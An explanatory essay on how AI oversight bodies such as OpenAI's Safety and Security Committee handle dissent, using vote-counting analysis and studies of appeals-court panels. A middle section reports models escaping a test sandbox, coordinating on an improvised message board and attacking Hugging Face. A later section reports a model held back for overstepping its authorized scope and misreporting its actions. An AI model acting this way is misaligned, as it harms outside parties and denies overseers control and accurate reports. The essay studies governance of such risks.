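# Designing oversight bodies for AI so that dissent improves decisions without stalling them

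## What AI oversight bodies decide and what dissent does in them

An AI oversight body is a group with a formal role in approving, delaying, stopping or reviewing an artificial intelligence system. Some of these bodies are inside the companies that build the systems, some are outside, and a few belong to governments. Their members often disagree because tests show only part of what a new model will do, and because people who accept the same test results can still weigh the model's possible harms and benefits differently. How a body uses that disagreement depends on its design: who gets a seat, how many votes a decision takes, and whether outsiders ever read the losing side's reasons.

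### Three kinds of body

A safety committee works inside a company, often as a committee of its board of directors, and reviews safety across many decisions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is one example. A model-release board decides only whether a particular model may be released. At Google DeepMind, the Launch Review forum "approves model releases" (Google, 2026). Such boards date back at least to 2021, when Microsoft and OpenAI set up procedures for a joint Deployment Safety Board. They agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release, and Microsoft lists GPT-4 among the models that went through one.

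A multi-stakeholder body draws its members from groups with different interests, such as governments, companies and the public. The EU's AI Act, for example, provides for an advisory forum with places for industry, civil society and academia.

Many releases never come before a voting group. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), executive officers or their delegates make the final decision. They receive a recommendation with arguments that safeguards have reduced the model's risk to low or medium, that its marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that it can be deployed securely. An employee who disagrees can use an internal reporting channel, with an anonymous option and protection from retaliation, but has no vote that must be counted.

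### Advice and binding power

An advisory body can only make recommendations, while a body with binding power can make decisions that others must follow. OpenAI created its committee to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024), and later gave it, alongside the full board, authority to delay a release.

Even a contract that makes an outside board's decisions binding cannot force the company to comply. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) explained that if the company refuses, the worst legal consequence is liability under the contract. The contract may also let the company's directors override the board, for instance if they reach the same majority that the board did. For a board inside the company, they thought legally binding decisions would be very difficult, if not impossible, to secure. They knew of only one ethics board with binding power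 at the time, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram.

Advisory bodies have more leverage than their name suggests. They can publish their advice, employees can threaten to leave, and shareholders can put pressure on the company. Members can also resign, which draws attention to their dissent, but each member can do this only once. In 2022 nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board. The resignations effectively ended the board after three years.

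The line between advice and power is also blurred in government. An American executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for early government access to the most capable models. Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance. The White House finalized the testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By October, Conner was calling the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of a power to stop among ten gaps in the country's approach to AI safety. Judging a body's power therefore requires looking beyond its formal label to what happens when a company ignores the body.

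### The vocabulary of a split vote

Dissent is a member's recorded disagreement with the decision, whether or not anyone publishes it. A concurrence is agreement with the outcome for different reasons. For example, most of a board might approve a model because its safeguards are strong, while one member approves it because the model is too weak to do much damage. They all vote to approve, but if someone broke the safeguards, only the one member's reason would still support approval.

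An abstention is a refusal to vote either way. Schuett and colleagues write that a member may abstain because they feel badly informed, are unsure, or mildly disapprove but don't want to block the decision. Members with a conflict of interest have to abstain. A veto is the power to single-handedly stop a decision. A quorum is the minimum number of members who must take part for a vote to count. A supermajority (Schuett and colleagues write "qualified majority") is any requirement above a bare majority, such as 67% or unanimity, which gives every member a veto.

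The way a board counts votes can decide whether a model is released. On a board of ten, a simple majority of all members is six votes. If the rule counts only the members present and seven attend, four members can release a model. Meta's Oversight Board counts by members present. Abstentions can also change the result. If five members vote to release, three vote against and two abstain, the release passes under a rule that counts only the votes cast. It fails under a rule that requires a majority of all ten members, because abstaining then has the same effect as voting against.

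A supermajority rule can favor either releasing a model or holding it back, depending on the default outcome, which is what happens if the body reaches no decision by its deadline. If a ten-member board needs 67% to approve a release, it needs seven votes, so the blocking threshold, the number of votes needed to stop a release, is four. If the model instead ships unless 67% of the board objects, the threshold rises to seven. Schuett and colleagues warn that a very high majority or quorum could bias a board towards inaction. For a release decision, that warning is incomplete without the default, because inaction may either keep the model in the laboratory or release it.

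### Unsafe release and false hold

An oversight body can err by approving a model it should have held (an unsafe release) or by holding a model that was safe to release (a false hold). It could avoid every unsafe release by holding all models, or every false hold by approving them all, so neither error rate means much without the other.

Let p be the probability that the model is unsafe, U the harm from releasing an unsafe model, and F the harm from holding a safe one. The expected harm is p × U if the board releases the model and (1 − p) × F if it holds it, so holding is better when p is greater than F / (F + U). If releasing an unsafe model would do four times as much harm as holding a safe one, the board should hold at any probability above 20%. If it would do 99 times as much, the threshold is 1%.

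Two members can agree that a model has a 5% chance of being unsafe and still vote in opposite directions because they disagree about how bad each possible mistake would be. Two others can agree about that but disagree about how likely the model is to be unsafe. More testing may settle the disagreement about likelihood, but it will do little to settle the one about how bad the mistakes would be.

Companies' procedures favour one kind of error over another, sometimes openly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes cases in which the company treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. That practice accepts some unnecessary precautions in exchange for fewer missed dangers. Microsoft requires that benefits outweigh the remaining risk, which explicitly takes into account what is lost when a model is held back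 unnecessarily.

Working out afterwards which error a board has made is harder. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers voiced security concerns. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorized behavior. Outsiders could not tell whether this was a correct hold or a false one. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, backed the decision and compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but said that the information released did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez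 of the University of Oxford also welcomed the hold, but wanted independent oversight and a way to determine how the company had made the decision.

An unsafe release tends to leave evidence in incidents and complaints, but wrongly holding back a safe model leaves very little, because nobody outside gets to use the model and find out that it was safe. A board member who fears blame therefore has some reason to err toward holding models back. Inside a company, commercial pressure favors release, since a late launch costs money immediately.

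Delaying a model's release can harm users. While a board waits, they go without whatever the new model does well, and if it has better safeguards than the one already in service, they keep using the worse one. A board's review may also add to other delays. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access, and any time a company's own board takes may come on top of that. Delay does the most damage when something needs to be stopped urgently. The bylaws of Meta's Oversight Board require at least eight weeks' notice for a meeting in person, but they allow remote meetings on two days' notice, or less in an imminent emergency. A body with only the eight-week procedure would be too slow to stop a model that was already causing harm.

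Delay can also be worthwhile if people use the time for useful work. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models two months earlier and tied the restart to additional safeguards. A delay that happens only because a committee cannot agree on a meeting date has no such benefit.

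### Four things dissent might do

A five-member board reviewing a model that can write and run code might have four members who favor release and one who objects. The objection could have at least four effects.

Dissent might moderate the outcome. For example, the majority might agree to release the model to a small group of trusted users first, an option that Microsoft's framework includes among its safeguards. The decision moves towards the objector's position even though nobody on the board has learned anything new. Whether that improves the decision depends on whether the majority was wrong to begin with.

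Dissent might bring in missing information. Suppose one of five members objects after reading a test log in which the model gets around a restriction. The other four have not read the log, and they change their votes when they learn what it contains.

Third, the objection may enforce the body's own rules. Suppose the board's charter requires an outside test before any release, and nobody has run one. The objector points this out, and the majority orders the test because it knows that the company's directors or a regulator may read the objection. This can work even if the objector is wrong about the model or persuades no one that it is dangerous.

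The objection might instead stall the decision. The objector asks for another report, then another meeting, and the launch date passes. If the model was dangerous, the delay will look wise, but the same tactics would have delayed a safe model for just as long.

Each of these effects requires different evidence. Researchers detect moderation by comparing the votes of groups with different members, as in studies of judges on appeal panels. This comparison can show that votes moved, but not that they moved towards the truth, because most contested appeals have no agreed right answer. To measure the gain from information, researchers need a problem with a known answer. To study enforcement, they need a rule, a record of when groups broke it, and preferably some variation in whether an outsider was watching. To study stalling, they need to measure how long decisions take.

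Evidence that mixed groups vote differently therefore does not directly support the claim that they would make fewer unsafe releases. Likewise, if a laboratory group solves puzzles better after an argument, we still know little about how long that argument would last in a company with a launch date. A single objection can also both correct a serious mistake and delay a decision by three weeks, and an assessment has to record both effects.

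### The five design questions of 2023

Schuett and colleagues, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI and Stanford University, made an early attempt to set out the design choices systematically. They defined an "ethics board" broadly as a collective body meant to promote an organization's ethical behavior. They asked what responsibilities it should have, which could range from advising directors and overseeing releases to serving as a contact point for whistleblowers, and whether it should be a separate legal entity or part of the company. They also asked who should sit on it, how it should make decisions and whether those decisions should be binding, and what money, information and outside expertise it needs.

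Membership and decision-making are the design questions that bear most directly on dissent. Schuett and colleagues note that a large board brings a wider range of views but has more difficulty reaching consensus, especially under a supermajority rule. Choosing the wrong members can end a board before it votes on anything. Google shut down an eight-member external council one week after announcing it, following resistance to some of the appointments. The paper also recommends that nobody be able to remove members over the substance of their decisions, which is about the most basic protection a dissenter can have.

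For dissent, the information a board receives matters more than its responsibilities or funding. A company may withhold information from its board or misrepresent it, and a dissenter who sees only what management provides may have nothing to add.

Schuett and colleagues catalog options for designing a board, with arguments for and against each and a handful of cases. They call the topic understudied, and they do not measure how any option affects a board's decisions. Dissent comes up mostly in passing, when they discuss members who abstain out of mild disapproval or resign in protest. They ask what a board should document and who should see it, but leave open whether that record should include the minority's reasons.

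## How AI companies' safety committees work today

Outsiders know more about the powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee than about the powers of most other companies' safety committees, because two state attorneys general insisted on having them in writing. Outsiders know much less about how the committee's members use those powers or how often they disagree.

### OpenAI's committee and the nonprofit above it

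OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. In September 2024 the board made it an independent oversight committee. Altman left, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) names three other members: the retired Army general Paul Nakasone, Sony's former general counsel Nicole Seligman, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases.

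The committee's legal position dates from October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI had first proposed ending the original nonprofit's oversight of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors. The committee belongs to the Foundation's board, so the company's board has no formal say over who sits on it.

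Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. A member who thinks the tests were badly designed can therefore argue for delaying the release of a model that passed them all, whereas without this power the member would have to show that the model had failed.

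The memorandum also requires directors, on safety and security matters, to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and to ignore stockholders' financial interests. In effect, directors may count less of the loss from wrongly holding a model. Suppose that wrongly holding a model would deprive its would-be users of 3 units of value and stockholders of 7, while releasing it if it were unsafe would do 90 units of harm. A director who counts everything should hold the model if its chance of being unsafe is above 10 / (10 + 90), or 10%. A director who ignores the stockholders' loss should hold it if that chance is above 3 / (3 + 90), or about 3%.

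A director could get around this by arguing that the mission requires OpenAI to be rich and ahead of its competitors. The committee's proceedings are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether its members accept that argument.

It is also unclear what happens if the committee splits evenly. The memorandum gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's safety-related actions, which suggests that the company can't release a model until the committee agrees. But the committee's power to halt a release suggests that the company can release a model unless the committee acts. If four members split two against two, the model would be held under the first reading and released under the second. The memorandum contains no voting rule or quorum for the committee. The contract containing the approval right went to the attorney general, but OpenAI has not published it.

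### The Safety Advisory Group

The committee is the last step in a longer process. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's procedure for severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group reviews reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and tells OpenAI's leadership whether it thinks the model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the committee oversees the decision.

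If leadership overrules the group, the committee is the next check. The committee is a much weaker check if its members see only the final recommendation and never learn that the people who studied the model disagreed with management.

The Advisory Group's role also has an uncertain legal footing. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the company faces penalties under California law if it breaks this second framework. The campaign also found that the framework omits the Advisory Group's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's announcement of the framework says the older document is still the foundation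 of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The group may well keep this responsibility in practice, but OpenAI appears to face less legal risk if it breaks that promise.

### Two formal delays

In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter declined to say whether OpenAI's safety committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026, he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said its requests for information or more data before a final review had also delayed models on many other occasions, and that it had met no pushback when it used its authority.

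The two formal requests for delay probably understate the committee's influence, because staff who know it can stop a release have good reason to treat its questions as requests to wait. But Kolter's quoted testimony doesn't include the total number of reviews, so the two delays could be a large or tiny share of the committee's decisions. It also leaves out which models were delayed, whether the delays made them safer, and whether the committee's members agreed.

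Management's lack of pushback is also hard to interpret. Management may respect the committee, or the committee may ask only for delays that management can easily accept. The best test would be a case in which executives badly wanted to release a model and the committee refused, but no such case is public.

### The critics' complaints and a new member

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain questioned whether the committee could do its job. All its members were part-time, and although the nonprofit had hired people to make grants, there was no public evidence that it had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. A year earlier, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, one of the report's signatories, had told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff.

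A part-time director who doubts a test result can do little about it alone. Without staff to read the logs, rerun the test or find an outside expert, the director has to ask the same company employees who produced the result. The memorandum obliges the company to give the nonprofit reasonable staff and resources without charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The nonprofit's directors therefore share responsibility if the committee lacks staff.

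Most of those directors also sit on the company's board. When the critics wrote their report, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not sit on both boards. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both in July, and each runs a business that is a significant OpenAI customer. A director on both boards has to weigh stockholders' interests in most company business but disregard them on safety matters.

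The agreements required a second nonprofit-only director within a year, and OpenAI met that requirement on September 9, 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests. The OpenAI Foundation put him on the safety committee and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

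The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the restructuring, notes that this still leaves just two nonprofit-only directors out of eleven. The proportion is higher on the safety committee. If the other members named in 2024 all remain, two of its five members sit only on the nonprofit's board. The three who sit on both boards could still outvote them under a simple majority rule.

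Outsiders can compare Christiano's published views with the committee's later decisions, which they cannot do for most of his colleagues. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at roughly 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. The statement is not dissent, because it does not concern any particular decision. He described his appointment as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and said the other committee members' seriousness encouraged him.

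At least once a year, OpenAI's company must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission. None had appeared when Not For Private Gain wrote in September, and the critics expected the first soon after the restructuring's anniversary in late October. They asked OpenAI to disclose in the report when and how the committee had delayed releases or required safeguards. The memorandum does not require the company to include that information, or to report votes or dissents.

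### The sandbox escape

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem had started by May 12, when AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other were already exchanging messages on an improvised internal board.

On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a particular evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. Around 700 agents eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement.

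An objection might have made a difference on June 27, when the evaluation continued, or on July 7, when testing resumed. OpenAI would have lost some testing time but could have restarted the evaluation later. According to the public record, OpenAI's responders gave the June advice, but the record doesn't identify who at the company decided to resume testing in July. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier containment failures. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but no committee vote or dissent about the incident is public.

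The committee's authority covers the development of models as well as their deployment, so these decisions were within its remit. But engineers may restart an internal test in an afternoon, without the set date and reports for review that come with a release. Unless a rule requires staff to alert the committee, its members may first hear of such a decision after it has caused harm.

It is also unclear whether the company followed its own rules in the aftermath. The *Preparedness Framework* calls for an update before any model reaches the "critical" capability level, because it does not yet specify safeguards for such models. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had designated its Astra model as critical in cyber operations without making that update. OpenAI said on August 18 that it would revise the framework, add safeguards and slow its training. It restarted its largest training run ten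 days later. A committee member could have objected to this order of events by pointing to the company's written procedure, without claiming to know how dangerous Astra was.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due for release in October. Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that Saachi Jain, the company's safety head, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope its users had authorized and whether it accurately reported what it had done. OpenAI said it would keep working on the same base model for later versions.

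Jain explained the decision, but the public accounts do not identify who had the final say. Under OpenAI's procedures, the Safety Advisory Group could have recommended the hold, executives could have chosen it themselves, or the committee could have asked for it. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) described the decision as "seemingly unilateral" on OpenAI's part and mentioned no committee. OpenAI has published no vote or dissent.

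There is no evidence that Christiano, who had joined the committee less than three weeks earlier, was responsible. The reported reasons concerned the model's honesty and restraint, which a threshold for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking, may not capture. They show why the committee's power to act even when a model hasn't crossed a risk threshold could be useful. If executives had wanted to go ahead, the committee could have held the model without first showing that it had crossed one.

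Jackson thought the hold was probably right but objected to a private company making that decision, because OpenAI loses money and customers when it delays and its competitors may not show the same restraint. An internal committee can do little about competitors, because even if all its decisions are correct, it has no power over their models.

### What reaches the committee

Part-time directors depend on employees to tell them what is going wrong, and events in 2026 raised doubts about whether employees would keep doing so. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

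In October three dismissed safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote to the committee and the Safety Advisory Group. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said that until they were dismissed, staff could disagree openly and were encouraged to draw on outside safety organizations. They believed their abrupt firing had made former colleagues afraid to do either. They denied leaking to the press and said they had stayed within the norms of the time. This is only their side of the dispute, and the company may have had reasons that they reject or do not know about.

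The dismissed employees' complaint about unclear rules deserves attention even if the company was right to dismiss them. Employees who don't know which conversations could get them fired will tend to avoid risky ones, including some that the committee needs to hear about. Giving directors more votes or lowering the blocking threshold would not fix this, because the employees' objections would never reach the meeting.

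### Anthropic's trust and the other companies

Anthropic's main outside check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, is further removed from individual releases. The trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the company's directors. On almost everything else, Anthropic's seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their company, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026).

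Trustees elect directors but don't vote on model releases. A trustee who thinks a release is dangerous can try to persuade the directors and, over time, help replace them, but replacing them is a slow way to stop an imminent launch.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave the final decision on releases to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. If they decided to deploy a model that needed stronger safeguards, they had to share the decision, supporting reports and any internal feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Employees could anonymously report suspected breaches to the officer, or complain to the board about the officer's own conduct. Anthropic has since revised the policy, but the arrangement is a useful model because staff feedback was supposed to reach people who could question the decision,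 even though staff who objected had no vote.

Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in a planned annual series, closes with commentary from the trust's trustees. They could use it to record disagreement with the company publicly, although a yearly commentary would come too late to affect most releases.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta disclose less about what happens when their reviewers disagree. Besides its Launch Review forum, Google DeepMind has an AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, that works on risks from very capable systems. Microsoft, as noted above, leaves the decision to executives. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, senior decision-makers review risk assessments. The framework commits Meta not to release a model rated "high" risk and to stop developing one rated "critical". Meta's Oversight Board has no role in these decisions.

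When an executive makes the decision, the process is fast, no quorum is needed, and everyone knows who is responsible. But objections are only advice, which the executive can set aside without leaving a record unless the procedure requires one.

### Three earlier conflicts

A company can bypass a review body without outvoting it, as Microsoft did with the joint Deployment Safety Board it set up with OpenAI in 2021. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's prior approval. Microsoft disputed this when Kevin Roose of the New York Times first reported it in 2024, but later confirmed it.

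In *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (Wall Street Journal, 2025), Keach Hagey reported that Altman told OpenAI's directors the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. When one director, Helen Toner, asked for the documents, she found that it had approved only one. Hagey also reported that Altman later told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need the joint board's review. The company's top lawyer told Murati he did not know where Altman had got that impression.

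No voting rule would have prevented this, because the problem arose before a vote. Toner's request for paperwork exposed the missing approvals. A release procedure could make that request automatic by requiring engineers to see a signed approval before they switch a model on.

In November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. The other two directors were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Four votes were legally enough, but the directors gave employees very little explanation. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, signed their letter. Within five days the company had agreed to bring Altman back. Of the four, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat, and he later joined the safety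 committee.

A law firm's review, as OpenAI summarized it in 2024, attributed the chief executive's removal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how employees would react if directors held back a dangerous model. But it shows that a legally binding vote can fail within days if employees refuse to accept it. A delay to a single release is much easier for them to accept than the loss of their chief executive, which may partly explain why Kolter's committee met no resistance.

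In spring 2022, Axon's ethics board, an advisory body, voted against a limited trial of Taser-equipped drones with police departments, reportedly by eight to four. A few weeks later, after a mass shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the company announced a much broader plan to use the drones in schools. Nine board members resigned in response, and Axon then paused the project.

The split vote was a fairly clear warning to Axon, since even the four members in the minority had supported only a limited trial. Axon ignored it with few immediate consequences because the disagreement was private, but the public resignations were harder to ignore.

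### What the companies disclose

The clearest public vote counts come from OpenAI's 2023 board and Axon's ethics board. On both boards, most of the members who voted with the majority left soon after. Little is known about the voting rules of the bodies that now review AI models, or about any dissents within them.

| Body | Membership | Power | Voting rule | Publication of dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
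| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Five if all the 2024 members remain, two of them on the nonprofit's board only | Can require safeguards or halt a release | Undisclosed | None; proceedings are confidential |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders from different departments | Recommends; leadership decides | Undisclosed | None known |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees who may not directly hold company stock | Elects a majority of directors | No vote on releases | Annual commentary; no dissents known |
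| Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Undisclosed | Approves releases | Undisclosed | None known |
| Microsoft's release process | Executive officers or their delegates | Decide on releases | No committee vote disclosed | Internal reporting channel; no publication known |
| Meta's release process | Senior decision-makers | Decide on releases | Undisclosed | None known |
| Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board | Joint body of the two companies | Reviewed models before release | Undisclosed | None known; bypasses emerged through the press |
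| OpenAI's nonprofit board, November 2023 | Six directors | Could remove the chief executive | Majority | The four directors in the majority became known; reasons were brief |
| Axon's ethics board, 2022 | Outside advisers | Advised the company | Majority recommendation | Split became public around the resignations |

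## What mixed-party panels of judges show about membership

AI companies disclose almost nothing about how their reviewers vote, so the best evidence on how membership changes a group's decisions comes from the US federal courts of appeals. These courts sit between the trial courts and the Supreme Court and decide tens of thousands of cases a year. A panel of three judges hears almost every case and decides it by majority vote.

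### A lottery for judges

Each court assigns judges to panels almost at random. Over thousands of cases, panels of three Democratic appointees therefore hear about the same mix of strong and weak appeals as panels of three Republican appointees. If the two kinds of panel rule differently, the difference comes from the judges. Researchers can also check whether the same judge votes differently depending on who else is on the panel.

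Judges aren't assigned to panels entirely at random, because courts have to work around vacations and the preferences of semi-retired judges. Cohen (2024), in *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions*, cites two studies that looked for such departures from randomness and found them small and unrelated to what researchers usually measure.

Most researchers measure a judge's ideology by the party of the president who appointed them. This is crude, since it classes a moderate and a hardliner the same way if the same president appointed both. But it is public, it exists for every judge, and nobody can adjust it after seeing how the judge voted. Cohen points out that a crude measure also tends to make real differences look smaller than they are.

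*Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals* (Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman, 2004) used this measure to test three hypotheses. The first, ideological voting, is that the two parties' appointees vote differently. The second, dampening, is that a judge's ideological tendency weakens when both colleagues come from the other party. The third, amplification, is that it strengthens when both come from the judge's own party. Dampening and amplification are panel effects, which are changes in how a judge votes depending on who else is on the panel.

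### What one judge from the other party does

Sunstein and colleagues collected 4,958 published decisions, with 14,874 individual votes, on subjects where they expected judges to divide. These included affirmative action, sex discrimination, disability, campaign finance, environmental regulation and abortion. For each subject they defined a "liberal" vote, such as a vote for the employee in a discrimination case or against a company challenging an environmental rule.

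Democratic appointees cast liberal votes 51% of the time and Republican appointees 38%. A judge's colleagues mattered about as much as the judge's own party. Judges of either party voted liberally 52% of the time when they sat with two Democratic appointees and 39% when they sat with two Republican appointees. On the subjects where party made a difference, a Democratic appointee sitting with two Republican appointees voted liberally about as often (45% of the time) as a Republican appointee sitting with two Democratic appointees (44%).

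Panels of three Democratic appointees reached liberal rulings in 61% of cases, compared with 50% for panels of two Democrats and one Republican, 39% for one Democrat and two Republicans, and 34% for three Republicans. Replacing one member of a unified panel with a judge from the other party therefore changed the rate of liberal rulings by 11 points for Democratic panels and only 5 for Republican panels, although the two remaining judges could still outvote the new member.

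Vote counting alone explains some of this pattern, because a judge from the other party can decide a case whenever the other two split, even if no judge influences another. Sunstein and colleagues calculated how much it could explain, using the subjects where panels differed. On those subjects, Republican appointees voted liberally 34% of the time and Democratic appointees 50%. If judges voted independently at those rates, three Republican appointees would produce a liberal majority with probability 3 × 0.34² × 0.66 + 0.34³, or about 27%. The same method gives 34% for a panel with one Democratic appointee, 42% for a panel with two and 50% for a panel with three.

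The actual figures were 29%, 36%, 49% and 64%. Adding one Democrat to an otherwise Republican panel moved the figure by 7 points, exactly as vote counting predicts, but adding one Republican to an otherwise Democratic panel moved it by 15, about twice the predicted 8. So most of the gap between the actual and predicted figures was on panels with a Democratic majority. Sunstein and colleagues call this tentative, because judges on these courts never vote alone and the rates of 34% and 50% already include any influence from fellow panel members.

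The imbalance also depended on the subject. In industry challenges to environmental rules, it ran the other way. All-Republican panels ruled against industry 27% of the time, and adding one Democrat raised that to 55%, while adding one Republican to a Democratic panel lowered the rate only from 72% to 62%. Much of this data came from Richard Revesz's 1997 study of the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears most such cases. Revesz concluded that the ideology of a judge's colleagues predicted the judge's vote better than the judge's own ideology did. Across many subjects, Sunstein and colleagues found that the two were about equally good predictors.

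### Does the pattern hold up?

The 2004 sample was small for the purpose and covered only published decisions, on subjects the researchers had picked because they were divisive. Cohen's study avoids all three limits by covering about 650,000 decisions from 1985 to 2020, most of them unpublished and most of them routine. In cases where one side looked weaker than the other, such as a prisoner suing prison officials, the weaker side did better 15% of the time before all-Republican panels. That share rose with each Democratic appointee, reaching 20% before all-Democratic panels. A panel's party composition helped predict outcomes in kinds of cases that make up more than 90% of the courts' work.

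Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler (2026) ran the newest test, in *Does Party Affiliation Trump Appointing President?*, on 32,771 panels from 2017 to 2025. They used a language model to help code outcomes as conservative or liberal and compared panels within the same court and year.

| Study and outcome | Three Republicans | Two Republicans, one Democrat | One Republican, two Democrats | Three Democrats | Shift from one Democrat | Shift from one Republican |
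|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein and colleagues: liberal rulings | 34% | 39% | 50% | 61% | 5 points | 11 points |
| Cohen: rulings for the weaker side | 15% | 16% | 17% | 20% | 1 point | 3 points |
| Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler: conservative rulings, as estimated for panels without Trump appointees | 68% | 62% | 53% | 46% | 7 points | 7 points |

In all three studies, having one judge from the other party affects the outcome. The studies differ on whether a lone Republican has a larger effect than a lone Democrat. In the newest data the two effects are equal, so the earlier imbalance probably reflected the years and subjects studied rather than a lasting difference between the parties. The later evidence gives a company little support for planning a board around the idea that one camp listens to its critics and the other doesn't, though the 2004 study alone might suggest it.

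Panel effects are also fairly recent. *Panel Composition and Voting on the U.S. Courts of Appeals over Time* (Kastellec, 2011) finds that all-Democratic and all-Republican panels ruled much alike from 1961 until the mid-1980s but were 23 points apart by 2000–2002. Using more data, Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler date the start of the split to the 1970s and estimate that the gap grew from about 5 points in 1970 to about 20 in 2025. The courts had three-judge panels, two parties and the same voting rule throughout, but mixing the parties did little until their appointees began to disagree about cases.

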